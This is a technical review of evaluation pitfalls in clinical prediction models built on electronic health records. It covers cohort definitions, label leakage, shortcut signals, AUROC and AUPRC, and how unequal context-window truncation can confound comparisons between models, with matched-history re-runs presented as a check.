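# Shortcut and confound checks in clinical machine learning: record truncation, cohort structure and observation windows

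## How a clinical prediction score is produced and what can change it

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital record to estimate the probability of a later event, such as death during the stay, readmission within 30 days or a new diagnosis. Researchers train these models on electronic health records (EHRs), which are hospital databases of diagnoses, drug orders, laboratory results and visits. They then rank the models on benchmarks, which are fixed tasks on shared data with a numerical score. A model can score higher because it estimates risk better, or because its developers tested it on easier patients, gave it more of each record, or let the input include part of the answer.

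Much of this work uses the same few datasets. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit (ICU) of one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022 and had 546,028 hospital stays in total. eICU covers only intensive care, but in many hospitals. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) uses 54,696 eICU stays from 205 hospitals. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) provides the coded histories of 6,739 Stanford patients from all departments, including people who were never in an emergency room or an ICU. It comes with 15 prediction tasks, none of which is in-hospital death.

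### From the record to a score

A good example to follow from start to finish is predicting, 24 hours after admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, used this task on MIMIC-IV to test a nine-billion-parameter language model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question instead of writing an answer. The prediction starts from the patient timeline, which lists the patient's recorded events in time order.

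Researchers first choose the cohort, the set of patients and prediction times they will use for training and testing. Lee and colleagues included adults who were still in hospital 24 hours after admission, which excluded anyone who died or went home before then. That left 331,203 admissions from 148,256 people, and 2.2% of the admissions ended in death.

Other groups use different inclusion rules. *ACES* (Xu, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that extracts a cohort using a short configuration file. Its example for in-hospital death requires at least five recorded events by hour 24 and excludes everyone who dies or leaves before hour 48. *Extracting a Prediction Task*, a tutorial from the Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS), a common format for patient timelines, covers a task on long ICU stays. It removes patients with do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care orders, on the grounds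 that the care team already knows what to expect. Papers often leave such rules out. Xu and colleagues cite an attempt to rebuild the cohorts of studies on MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, that failed to do so reliably more than half the time.

The next choice is the prediction time, when the model must give its estimate using only data available by then. Here it is hour 24, but papers use "hospital mortality" for tasks with different prediction times. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) predicts at the moment of admission. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) predicts at midnight on the day of admission, and *FoMoH* (Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) at 48 hours, for patients with at least two years of earlier records. The scores are not directly comparable, because a model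 that has two days of blood results is solving an easier problem than one that has an arrival time and an old history.

The prediction horizon is the period after the prediction time in which the outcome counts. For in-hospital death it runs to the end of the stay, which may be one more day or several weeks. For readmission it is usually a fixed 30 days. Even death can be labeled in more than one way. PyHealth, an open-source library for clinical machine learning, takes the label from the discharge code and removes both the discharge event and the death event from the input. In the public demo subset of MIMIC-IV, when a patient dies in hospital, the separate death event is recorded a few hours after the discharge event. A rule that scans forward to whichever event comes first, as the ACES example does, would count that patient as a survivor.

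The researchers then choose the observation window, which is the part of the record before the prediction time that the model receives. Lee and colleagues used the preceding 365 days. They also removed diagnoses and billing groups time-stamped at discharge, because these are not available at hour 24. *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (van de Water, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) uses only the first 24 hours in the ICU for its mortality task. A few studies measure the window back from the end of the stay, although clinicians don't know in advance when that will be. For example, *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (2026) uses chest X-rays from the last 48 hours before discharge.

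The data left in the window must be converted into model input. Lee and colleagues wrote them out as compact structured text. Models built for coded records turn each event into tokens, the units a model processes, and Guo and colleagues compare two ways to do this. A glucose result in the third decile can be a single token for "glucose, third decile", or two tokens, one for the test and one for the decile. The second method uses more tokens for the same history.

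Every such model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can take in at once. When a record is too long, the developers truncate it, usually by dropping the oldest events. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) keeps the patient's demographic details and as much recent history as fits into 2,048 tokens. EHRSHOT timelines average 6,174 events, so even at one token per event, that window would hold only about a third of an average timeline. Models with different windows or token schemes can therefore receive different amounts of history for the same patient. In *How Should Transformers Encode Numeric Values in Electronic Health Records?* (2026), one method uses one token per laboratory value and the methods compared with it use two, all within 1,024 tokens.

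Many of the models in these comparisons are foundation models for patient records. Their developers first train a large network on the timelines of many patients without outcome labels, often by having it predict the next event. The network then turns each new timeline into a list of numbers, and researchers need only fit a small classifier to those numbers for each task. CLMBR-T-base, which Wornow and colleagues released with EHRSHOT, has 141 million parameters and was trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients.

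The last step is training and testing. The researchers split the patients into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a held-out test set. They split by patient, not by admission, so that no patient's stays appear in more than one set. MedJev needed no task-specific training. The main comparison model, XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, was trained on labelled admissions. On the same test admissions, MedJev reached an AUROC of 0.926 and XGBoost 0.902. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.054 in MedJev's favour to 0.006 in XGBoost's, so it is unclear whether the two models differ in performance.

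### What AUROC and AUPRC measure

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it. A model that guesses gets 0.5. With $n_+$ patients who died, $n_-$ who survived, and a score $s$ for each,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+\,n_-}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{died}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{survived}}\Big[\mathbf{1}(s_i>s_j)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}(s_i=s_j)\Big]$$

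where the bracket is 1 if the patient who died has the higher score, one half for a tie and 0 otherwise.

For example, a model might give scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who died, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who survived. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The patient at 0.9 outranks all three survivors, and the patient at 0.4 outranks two. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

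AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores. MedJev's average predicted risk of death was 31% in a test set where 2.6% of patients died, which would make its raw probabilities useless at the bedside. Lee and colleagues corrected them with a small set of labelled examples, and the AUROC stayed at 0.926 because the correction changed every score but kept the same ranking.

The AUROC also depends on the cohort. If a healthy patient with a score of 0.05 is added to the five, both patients who died score higher than that patient. Seven of the eight pairs are then in order, and the AUROC rises to 0.88 with no change to the model.

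AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of flagged patients who die) against recall (the share of all deaths that are flagged) as the threshold for a flag is lowered. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common the outcome is. For the original five patients, the usual stepwise estimate averages the precision at each death, 1 out of 1 and then 2 out of 3, which also gives 0.83. Adding a second copy of every survivor leaves the AUROC unchanged (10 pairs out of 12) but lowers the precision at the second death to 2 out of 4 and the AUPRC to 0.75. A model that guesses at random gets an AUPRC close to the outcome rate, which is about 0.02 for in-hospital death in MIMIC-IV.

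AUPRC is hard to compare across hospitals. In the experiments of van de Water and colleagues, the same kind of tree model predicted ICU death with an AUROC of 0.857 and an AUPRC of 0.36 on eICU. On a dataset from Amsterdam, the AUROC was lower, at 0.845, but the AUPRC was higher, at 0.54. The researchers attributed the higher AUPRC to the higher death rate in the Amsterdam data.

### When a difference belongs to the model

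A difference between two scores can be attributed to the model only if the patients, their events and their labels were the same. Even good papers often meet only part of this condition.

Lee and colleagues tested MedJev and XGBoost on the same admissions, with the same labels and events from the same 365 days. MedJev received a compact summary of those events, while XGBoost received counts of every code and the last value of each measurement. XGBoost learned from at most 1,000 labelled examples out of a training set of 265,273 admissions, so its score of 0.902 is that of a tree model trained on few labels. The comparison is fair for a hospital with few labels of its own, but it is a poor guide to which method is better when labels are plentiful.

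Pang and colleagues compared six foundation models on the records of a New York hospital. They excluded patients with no data in the observation period so that every model was evaluated on the same people, but the models did not receive the same events. Three had a context window of 2,048 tokens and used no laboratory results, while the other three had a window of 8,192 tokens and used every type of data. If one of the models with the longer window performs best, the comparison does not show whether its architecture or the extra information is responsible.

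### Confound, shortcut and leakage

A confound is something other than the model that differs between two compared conditions and changes the score. One example is the minimum length of stay required for inclusion. To predict ICU death at hour 24, van de Water and colleagues normally excluded stays shorter than 30 hours. When they relaxed the limit to 24 hours on HiRID, another intensive care dataset, all five of their models gained between 0.032 and 0.034 in AUROC. The best and worst of the five had differed by 0.009 with the 30-hour limit. If two papers use these different limits, the difference between their models' scores will therefore mostly reflect the limits.

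A shortcut is a signal that predicts the label in the test data but is not the clinical signal the model is meant to use. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) points out that staff decide which tests to order according to the patient's condition. The number of blood tests on the first day therefore carries information about how worried the staff were. A model can rank patients quite well by that number while learning little about the test results themselves. The count is known at hour 24, so the model is not using future information. The shortcut becomes a problem when another hospital, or the same one a year later, orders tests by a different routine. To study this problem, *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) adds the timing and frequency of measurements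 as a separate layer of input, then deletes observations to see how the predictions change.

Leakage is the use of information that would not be available at the prediction time. Diagnosis codes are an example, because hospitals finalise them for billing only after the patient has left. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three simple models on only these codes and got AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976 for in-hospital death on MIMIC-IV. Among the most influential codes were brain death, cardiac arrest and an encounter for palliative care. Albu and colleagues also count it as a leak when information from test patients reaches the training data. MedJev may have this kind of leak, because Lee and colleagues adapted its underlying model on MIMIC-IV's free-text notes, and the test results are affected if those included notes from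 test patients.

Leakage, shortcut learning and confounding overlap. Ramadan and colleagues treat the billing codes as a form of shortcut learning too, because a code for brain death predicts the label but gives no useful information about risk at hour 24. The 24-hour rule on HiRID is a confound between papers, but van de Water and colleagues had set the 30-hour limit to prevent leakage, because the extra patients included under the 24-hour rule include some who were already dying, or dead, when the model made its prediction.

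The hardest case to classify is in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026). A model that predicts cancer from mammograms can infer from an image's appearance roughly when it was taken. Recent patients have had less time for an outcome to be recorded, so the date carries information about how the researchers built the label. The image is available at prediction time, so in that sense nothing leaks, but Xu and colleagues call this leakage and describe the mechanism as a shortcut.

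A shortcut or leak becomes a confound when only one of the two models being compared has access to it. When both have access, the comparison can still mislead even if the patients, events and labels are the same, because both scores are too high and the higher-scoring model may only be making more use of the flaw.

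## When a context limit gives models different amounts of history

If a context window holds $L$ tokens and a model uses $k$ tokens per event on average, only about $L/k$ events fit. When a patient has more events than that, truncation removes the oldest ones, and a model with a larger $k$ loses more of the record.

### How many events fit in a window

Suppose a patient has 1,000 recorded events before the prediction time, 800 of them laboratory results, and two models each have a window of 1,024 tokens. Model A turns every event into one token, so the whole record fits. Model B uses one token for the name of a test and another for its value, so the record takes 800 × 2 + 200 = 1,800 tokens, an average of 1.8 per event. Its window holds only about the last 569 events (1,024 / 1.8), or 57% of the record. If the events came at a steady rate over a ten-day hospital stay, model A's input starts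 at admission and model B's starts on the fifth day.

The share also depends on where the laboratory results fall in the record. If they are the 800 most recent events, model B receives only 512 events. If the 200 other events are the most recent, it receives 612. A paper about the two models would still list the same 1,024-token window for both. The comparison of number encodings in the previous section has this design.

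Differences of this size are common in practice. Guo and colleagues turned the records of a Toronto children's hospital into tokens in eight ways. Splitting events into several tokens produced 1.8 to 2.0 times as many tokens as using one per event. Separate tokens for the time between events added another 7% to 16%. These time tokens took up space without improving performance, since a model given only the order of events scored 0.003 higher in AUROC than one that had them.

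An event takes many more tokens when a language model reads the record as text, because the name of a drug or test takes several. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (Gupta, Delaney and Russo) reports a median of 7.41 tokens per event, with quartiles of 7.04 and 7.81, for MIMIC-IV events written out as descriptions with their values and the time elapsed. The table gives the number of recent events that fit at each of these token counts.

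| Context window (tokens) | 1 token per event | 1.8 tokens per event | 7.41 tokens per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 284 | 69 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 569 | 138 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 1,138 | 276 |
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 4,551 | 1,106 |
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 8,889 | 2,159 |

A language model needs about 16,000 tokens to hold the events that a model with one token per event holds in 2,048. Gupta and colleagues used these two limits to give most of their models the same events. Two models had windows too short for this. BioClinical ModernBERT, a medical text model, has a window of 8,192 tokens, and CLMBR-T, the Stanford model, has a window of 496. CLMBR-T still reached an AUROC of 0.915 in predicting in-hospital death, compared with 0.911 for a transformer that received up to 2,048 events. But CLMBR-T was trained on far more patients, so the two scores do not show how much its short window reduced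 its performance.

Context windows also vary widely between models. *Context Clues* (Wornow, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 earlier models for patient records. Nine have windows of 512 tokens or fewer, and the longest is 8,192. Windows are short mainly because a standard transformer compares every token with every other, so a window four times as long needs about 16 times the computation.

### Which patients lose history

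A 512-token limit removes nothing from most patients' records if each event takes one token. Among the 2.57 million patients whose records Wornow and colleagues used for training, the median record has 121 events. The mean is 1,364 and the longest record has 890,048, so a small group of patients accounts for most of the data and for most of what truncation removes.

In *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues report the share of patients whose records exceed a limit of 2,048 tokens. In MIMIC-IV, the share was 14.2% with the token scheme of ETHOS, an earlier model that predicts a patient's next events. It was 22.2% with their own scheme, which produced about 1.6 times as many tokens in total from the same release of the data. In eICU, their own scheme gave 43.1%, about twice its share in MIMIC-IV. Intensive care generates measurements around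 the clock, and the median eICU record has 1,719 tokens, compared with 512 in MIMIC-IV.

These percentages describe whole records, so they only roughly indicate how many predictions truncation affects. A prediction uses only the events before the prediction time, which makes the affected share smaller. But patients with long records often have many admissions and therefore many predictions, which makes it larger. Placidi and colleagues found that the typical MIMIC-IV patient has a few hundred tokens, while the typical mortality or ICU readmission prediction involves a patient with about 1,000 tokens.

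Patients whose records exceed the limit are often the sickest, because people with serious illness come to hospital more often, stay longer and have more tests, all of which add events. Wornow and colleagues make this point about hospital use, and Placidi and colleagues found that outcomes are more common among patients with longer records. But a healthy person who has used the same hospital for 20 years can also have a long record, and someone who arrives critically ill for the first time has a short one.

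For a patient in intensive care, the recent events are mostly repeated measurements. If a stay produces 250 events a day, a window of 512 events covers about two days, and an old diagnosis of heart failure or cancer falls outside it unless staff recorded it again. They often do, because hospitals carry diagnoses forward from visit to visit for billing, which Wornow and colleagues call copy-forwarding. This helps keep old diagnoses in the window, but the repeated codes leave less room for other events.

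### What more history is worth

Wornow and colleagues trained 16 models of about 120 million parameters each, all with one token per event. The models used four architectures. The two transformers, GPT and Llama, had context windows of 512 to 4,096 tokens. The other two, Mamba and Hyena, had windows of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, and their computation grows more slowly with input length. The researchers tested every model on 14 of the EHRSHOT tasks by fitting a simple classifier to its output.

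Mamba with the longest window had the best average AUROC, 0.807. The best earlier model, CLMBR-T, had 0.777 with a window of 512. Llama also improved as its window grew, but GPT showed no clear trend.

The gain of 0.03 combines a new architecture with a longer window. Comparing CLMBR-T with Mamba at 1,024 tokens is one check on how much the architecture contributed. On six of the eight tasks about hospital operations and laboratory results, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Mamba was 0.014 better on one of the other two and 0.005 worse on the other. The architecture alone therefore seems to have contributed little on these tasks. The tasks on new diagnoses are much noisier. For celiac disease, which has 21 positive labels in the test set, Mamba's advantage at 1,024 tokens was 0.102, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.076 to 0.262. A difference of that size on one task moves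 the average over 14 tasks by 0.007.

Even within one architecture, the experiment does not isolate the value of the extra events at test time. Wornow and colleagues used the same window for training and testing, so the model with a 16,384-token window also learned from longer stretches of each long record, and its weights differ from those of the model with 1,024. The gain could come from the different training or from the extra events at test time. This matters to someone who wants to know how much of the gap between two finished models is due to unequal history, but not to someone choosing which model to build, because the longer window brings both effects.

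Longer windows improved predictions by almost the same amount for patients with the most and least repetitive records, so crowding by repeated codes explains little of the benefit. The improvement was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, for which lower is better. Moving Mamba from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens lowered the score from 0.0790 to 0.0746 for the most repetitive quarter of patients and from 0.0644 to 0.0605 for the least repetitive quarter.

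Testing a fixed model gives a cleaner answer. *TrajOnco* (Zeng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini, a general language model not trained on the task, to estimate from records whether a patient would be diagnosed with lung cancer a year later. The model read each record in pieces of up to 16,000 tokens, passed a running summary and a list of key events from one piece to the next, and then gave a risk score from 1 to 10. The test set had 500 patients who developed lung cancer and 500 who did not, matched by age and sex.

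Zeng and colleagues then cut each record to its most recent 2,000 tokens and raised the limit in steps to 256,000. The average history grew from 0.5 to 5.7 years, and the AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.789. The patients, labels and model weights stayed the same, so the 0.175 gain comes entirely from the input. Part of it may come from information about the record itself, such as how long the patient has been using the hospital, rather than from particular clinical events.

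Adding more history can also stop helping before the model has seen the full record. *Traj-CoA* (2025) tested MedGemma, Google's medical language model, on predicting lung cancer within a year of a chest scan from the latest part of each patient's record. The AUROC was 0.627 with 4,000 tokens, 0.668 with 8,000 and 0.738 with 16,000. It then stayed at 0.739 with 32,000 and 0.737 with 64,000, although more than half of the patients with cancer had records longer than 61,000 tokens. The test set had only 28 patients with cancer, so each score has a margin of error of about 0.1, and the overall pattern is more informative than the change from one context length to the next.

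### When more input lowers the score

Some models perform worse when they receive more of the record. Wornow and colleagues found that Hyena's average AUROC fell sharply once its window exceeded 4,096 tokens, while Mamba kept improving on the same data.

Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, found the same with language models. They wrote each EHRSHOT record as a list of plain descriptions, used a language model to turn the list into numbers, and fitted a simple classifier for each task. Three models of similar size did best at different lengths: Qwen3-Embedding-8B at 4,096 tokens, Qwen2-Embedding-7B at 2,048, and a version of Llama 3.1 at 1,024 to 2,048. At 8,192 tokens the scores of the Qwen2 and Llama models fell substantially, but Qwen3's did not. Comparing the three at 8,192 tokens alone would therefore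 make Qwen3's lead look larger than it is when each model has its best length.

One common explanation is that language models make poor use of information in the middle of a long input, which is why TrajOnco reads the record in pieces. MedGemma's results partly fit this explanation. When the researchers filled the model's context window from both ends of the record instead of only the most recent part, the AUROC fell from 0.743 at 32,000 tokens to 0.714 at 64,000.

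Hegselmann and colleagues also varied the observation window, from one hour to the full record, with the token limit fixed at 8,192. Qwen3 did best with one year of history, Qwen2 with one month and Llama with one week. A simpler model that counts how often each code occurs, and has no token limit, kept improving as the window grew. The older events contained useful information, but the language models could not use all of it. A longer window also makes the text longer, so this test does not show whether the language models had trouble with old events or with long inputs.

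*Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (Dippel, Yu and colleagues, 2025) varied the look-back while keeping every model's window at 512 tokens. The researchers followed 42,820 patients in Sweden from their first heart failure diagnosis in hospital. They predicted death within a year and what they call clinical instability, mostly unplanned returns to hospital. They filled the window with events from the latest hospital stay only, that stay and the year before it, that stay and the three years before it, or as much of the record as fitted.

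The best look-back depended on the model. A transformer based on BERT, an older language-model design, did better with a three-year limit, and a newer version, ModernBERT, did better with a one-year limit. The Llama model that the researchers recommend predicted instability no better with any shorter look-back than with a full context window. A comparison that gives every model the same look-back can therefore favour whichever model that look-back suits.

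The cut-off in years has no effect on a patient whose latest stay alone fills the 512 tokens, because all four settings then produce the same input. This was rare in the cohort, where the median record had 153 events and three quarters had 324 or fewer. These short records also explain why the researchers could use such a short window. The result would not carry over to a cohort of patients with decades of care.

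Dippel and colleagues also tried to fit more history into the same context window by averaging repeated measurements within each day. This raised the Llama model's AUPRC from 0.574 to 0.582 for predicting death and lowered it from 0.555 to 0.549 for predicting instability. Both changes are well within the confidence intervals, which extend about 0.02 on each side, so the study gives no strong reason to prefer either input.

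### Why these effects can exceed the gaps between models

Published differences between good models are usually small. On Zeng and colleagues' lung cancer patients, the AUROC was 0.765 for a single language model call with the whole input, 0.785 for TrajOnco, and 0.796 for XGBoost trained on about 337,000 other patients. With 500 patients in each group, the standard error of each score is about 0.014. Going from 2,000 to 256,000 tokens of context had nearly nine times as large an effect as the gap between TrajOnco and the single call. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the larger and newer GPT-5 made little difference.

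On EHRSHOT, Hegselmann and colleagues reported average AUROCs of 0.769 for Qwen3, 0.769 for CLMBR-T and 0.777 for the model that counts codes. To save space, they had kept only the most recent occurrence of each code. When they kept the first occurrence instead, Qwen3's score fell to 0.721, a drop six times the gap between the best and worst of the three models. On the laboratory tasks it fell from 0.842 to 0.715, since an old blood result predicts the next one poorly. Both versions of the input had the same token limit, so giving two models equal token counts does not guarantee that they receive equally useful events.

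This pattern arises because good models trained on the same events tend to learn the same strong signals and so score similarly, whereas no architecture can use events outside its context window.

The effect on AUROC also depends on which patients lose history, because every patient with the outcome has equal weight in the score. Suppose that truncation affects a fraction $p$ of the patients who die, and that losing their older events lowers the share of survivors they outrank by $d$. If the scores of all other patients stay the same, the AUROC falls by

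$$\Delta = p \times d$$

For example, truncation might affect 14% of all patients but 30% of those who die, because the sickest patients have the longest records. If each truncated patient who dies then outranks 78% of survivors instead of 85%, the AUROC falls by 0.30 × 0.07 = 0.021. Gupta and colleagues found that their best language model beat a transformer using codes by the same amount on three of their four tasks. They gave both models the same events, so truncation does not explain their result. In a study that did not do this, truncation could produce a lead of the same size even if the models did not otherwise differ.

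Unequal windows can also change how models compare. In the main results of *Traj-CoA*, MedGemma had an AUROC of 0.743 with a 32,000-token window, and Clinical ModernBERT, a smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task, had 0.749 with an 8,000-token window. With the same 8,000-token window and truncation rule as ModernBERT, MedGemma scored 0.647, about 0.1 lower. The two models therefore perform about equally when each uses the longest input it can, but ModernBERT does better when both get the same input. The first comparison may be more useful to a hospital choosing a system.

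The largest effects come from extreme comparisons, such as 2,000 tokens with 256,000, which few researchers would publish. A twofold difference in tokens per event is more typical, and its effect depends on the context limit. When MedGemma received the latest events, doubling the window from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens added 0.070 to the AUROC, and doubling it again added 0.001.

With a long enough window, a twofold difference in token count may not matter. Guo and colleagues found that using one token per event gave an AUROC 0.008 higher, on average, than splitting events into several tokens, and it was better on 73 of 74 tasks. The split version used up to twice as many tokens, which could have cut off more history, but the models had a window of 32,768 tokens and patients in the hospital's training data averaged about 84 events each. The gap did not change when the researchers limited both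 versions to the same 14,000 events at test time. It disappeared only when they removed the measured values from both versions and left the bare codes. The advantage came from having a test and its result in the same token, so the model did not have to learn how to combine them.

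## Re-running a comparison with the same history for every model

Guo and colleagues' last test, which limited both token schemes to the same events, is a simple matched-history re-run. In such a re-run, researchers repeat a comparison and give every model the same clinical events for each patient. If a model keeps its lead, longer history did not cause it. If the lead shrinks, the size of the drop shows how much of the lead came from the extra events.

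### How to match the history

The first step is to find how many of a patient's latest events fit in each model's context window. The smallest of these numbers becomes the limit for all the models. If $t_m(i,n)$ is the number of tokens that model $m$ needs for the latest $n$ events of patient $i$, and $L_m$ is its window, the limit for that patient is

$$n_i = \min_{m}\;\max\{\,n : t_m(i,n)\le L_m\,\}$$

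In the earlier example of a patient with 1,000 events, model A could fit all of them but model B only the latest 569. In the re-run, both models get the latest 569, each in its own format, and almost half of model A's window stays empty. The limit differs between patients because laboratory results take up more of model B's tokens than diagnoses do. Sex and year of birth usually come at the start of a record, so researchers have to keep them separately or truncation will remove them.

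The researchers then retrain the models on the shortened records and compare them on the same test patients. Cutting the records only at test time takes less computation, but a model trained on long records may do badly on short ones because they differ from its training data, which would exaggerate the value of the removed events. For a strict comparison, the retraining should include pretraining, in which a foundation model learns from unlabelled timelines, but this often takes too much computation to repeat.

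Finally, the researchers report how many patients the cut affected, preferably separately for patients with and without the outcome, because the effect on AUROC depends mostly on how many patients with the outcome lose history. The share of records cut can be uninformative when it is very high. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) reports that language models answered questions about patient records less accurately when the answer required more reasoning steps. About 95% of records were truncated regardless of the number of steps, which the paper takes as evidence that missing context was not the cause. But a record that lost 5% of its text and one that lost 90% both count as truncated, so equal truncation rates do not show that records lost similar amounts of text at each number of steps.

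### Dividing a gain between the history and the model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper reports an AUROC of 0.823 for a new model and 0.800 for an old one, and the new model also uses a longer patient history. Testing both models with both history lengths gives four scores.

| | Short history | Long history |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.800 | 0.820 |
| New model | 0.802 | 0.823 |

The headline gain is 0.023. Giving the old model the long history raises its score to 0.820, so the history accounts for 0.020 of the gain and the new model for the remaining 0.003. Changing the model first gives a similar split, with 0.002 from the model and 0.021 from the history. The two orders differ by 0.001 because the new model gains slightly more from the extra events.

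The results can differ much more between orders when one model performs poorly on long input, as Hyena did. Mamba's advantage over Hyena depends on the length at which researchers compare them, so a single number for the effect of the architecture would be misleading.

Often one of the four scores is missing because an old model with a fixed window cannot read the long history unless someone trains a new version. Most researchers can therefore match the histories only at the short length. In *Traj-CoA*, for example, the researchers could shorten MedGemma's input to match Clinical ModernBERT's, but they could not test ModernBERT on four times as much text.

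### Laboratory values in one token or two

Montgomery, Igel and colleagues ran this check in *How Should Transformers Encode Numeric Values in Electronic Health Records?*, which compares ways of giving a model laboratory results. One method, FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation), puts the test and its value into a single token. It multiplies the model's internal representation of the value by one set of numbers and adds another, and both sets depend on the test. The two main alternatives sort the value into a bin and use one token for the test and another for the bin. All the methods were limited to 1,024 tokens, so FiLM could cover more history.

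Montgomery and colleagues used hospital records from two Danish regions to predict breast cancer, lung cancer and stroke in people aged 60 and over. They trained the models on records up to 2022 and tested them on new cases in 2023, with about 29,000 test patients for breast cancer and 57,000 for each of the other two tasks. They then repeated all three tasks with FiLM's window shortened to match the other methods. The shortened version performed about as well as the original on each task, with no statistically significant difference. They concluded that access to longer histories was not the main reason for the differences between methods.

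This test could have found only a small difference, because more than 95% of the patients had exactly the same input in both runs. With its full window, FiLM lost events for 3.9% of test patients on each task. With the matched window, it lost events for 4.8% on breast cancer and 4.9% on the other two tasks. If 5% of the patients with the outcome lost events, and each then outranked 7 percentage points fewer of the patients without it, the AUROC would fall by 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.0035. The test could easily miss a real effect of that size, and a non-significant difference does not show that two models are equal.

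The result still shows that FiLM's use of fewer tokens could have made little difference for these Danish patients. It is much less informative about intensive care, where Placidi and colleagues found that 43% of eICU records exceeded a limit twice as long. No method was best on all three diseases, so there was also no consistent lead to explain. FiLM's clear advantage was on synthetic tasks, such as judging whether the product of several inserted laboratory values was above the median, and the researchers did not repeat those tasks with a matched window.

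### One cut for most of the models

Gupta and colleagues designed their comparison with matched histories from the start. For each patient, they kept the latest events that fitted limits of 2,048 events and 16,000 tokens of text, and gave them to every model that could take them, in that model's own format. They did not run an unmatched comparison, so the study cannot show how much unequal history would have changed the results. They also do not report the share of patients whose records exceeded the limits.

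The results for the two models with shorter windows are harder to interpret. CLMBR-T missed events because of its short window, and also because the researchers had to translate MIMIC-IV's codes into the vocabulary it had learned at Stanford. The translation covered only 79.4% of recorded events, and the rest were left out of the input. After fine-tuning, CLMBR-T predicted ICU death with an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.887 for Mistral-7B, the best language model. The short window, the missing codes and the model itself could each be responsible for the gap.

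The comparison is more informative where CLMBR-T scores higher. Its AUPRC for ICU death was 0.406, compared with 0.370 for the transformer that used up to 2,048 codes. CLMBR-T had less history, so unequal history cannot explain its lead unless the extra events hurt the transformer's performance. The lead may instead come from training data, since CLMBR-T was trained on 2.57 million patients and the transformer on about 292,000.

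BioClinical ModernBERT, which could read about half as much text as Mistral, scored 0.824 on ICU death. It also has 150 million parameters to Mistral's seven billion and lacked Mistral's extra training on MIMIC-IV timelines. A hospital can use the score to judge what to expect from this model as it stands. To isolate the effect of the shorter window, the researchers would have to rerun Mistral with its input cut to 8,192 tokens. For CLMBR-T, they would also have to remove the untranslated events from every other model's input.

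Even with the same events, Mistral and the code-based transformer differ in both the network and the wording of the input. Gupta and colleagues therefore ran an ablation that kept Mistral but replaced each description, such as the name of a drug, with one new token for its code, which they called an atomic code. Both versions had the same two stages of training. The table gives Gupta and colleagues' AUROCs for both versions, with the transformer for comparison.

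| Task | Mistral, descriptions | Mistral, atomic codes | Transformer, codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICU mortality | 0.887 | 0.772 | 0.866 |
| ICU readmission | 0.794 | 0.703 | 0.773 |
| Hospital mortality | 0.932 | 0.871 | 0.911 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.765 |

Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.772 without the descriptions, so the size of the network does not explain its lead. The 0.115 drop is not a good measure of what the descriptions add, because the version with atomic codes is a poor example of what a code-based model can do. It scored 0.094 lower than a smaller transformer trained on codes from the beginning. It had to learn representations for about 15,000 new codes while its original weights stayed fixed, and it had only 5 GPU-hours of pretraining on patient records, compared with 96 for the transformer. Mistral's lead over the transformer when it has the descriptions,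 0.021 on three of the tasks and 0.010 on the fourth, is a better estimate of what a hospital would gain from using them together.

Two further ablations suggest that the meaning of the words matters. The AUROC for ICU death fell to 0.766 when the researchers replaced each description with a unique meaningless identifier, and to 0.791 when they swapped descriptions among a patient's events of the same type, so that the text still looked medical but was wrong. Both ablations kept the order of events the same.

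### Retrieval and summaries against the most recent notes

Clinical notes are often too long for any context window, so many systems select or compress them first. Retrieval systems give the language model only the passages closest in meaning to a question. Other systems have a language model summarise the record. The simplest alternative is to use the most recent notes, up to the same number of tokens. A method that cannot beat this baseline has not shown that its selection is worth the added complexity.

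Myers, Dligach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs*, made this comparison on three tasks, each with 200 hospital stays of at least a week. They gave three language models either 20, 40 or 60 retrieved passages or about the same amount of the most recent notes, from 3,000 to 8,000 tokens. They also tried up to 128,000 tokens of recent notes.

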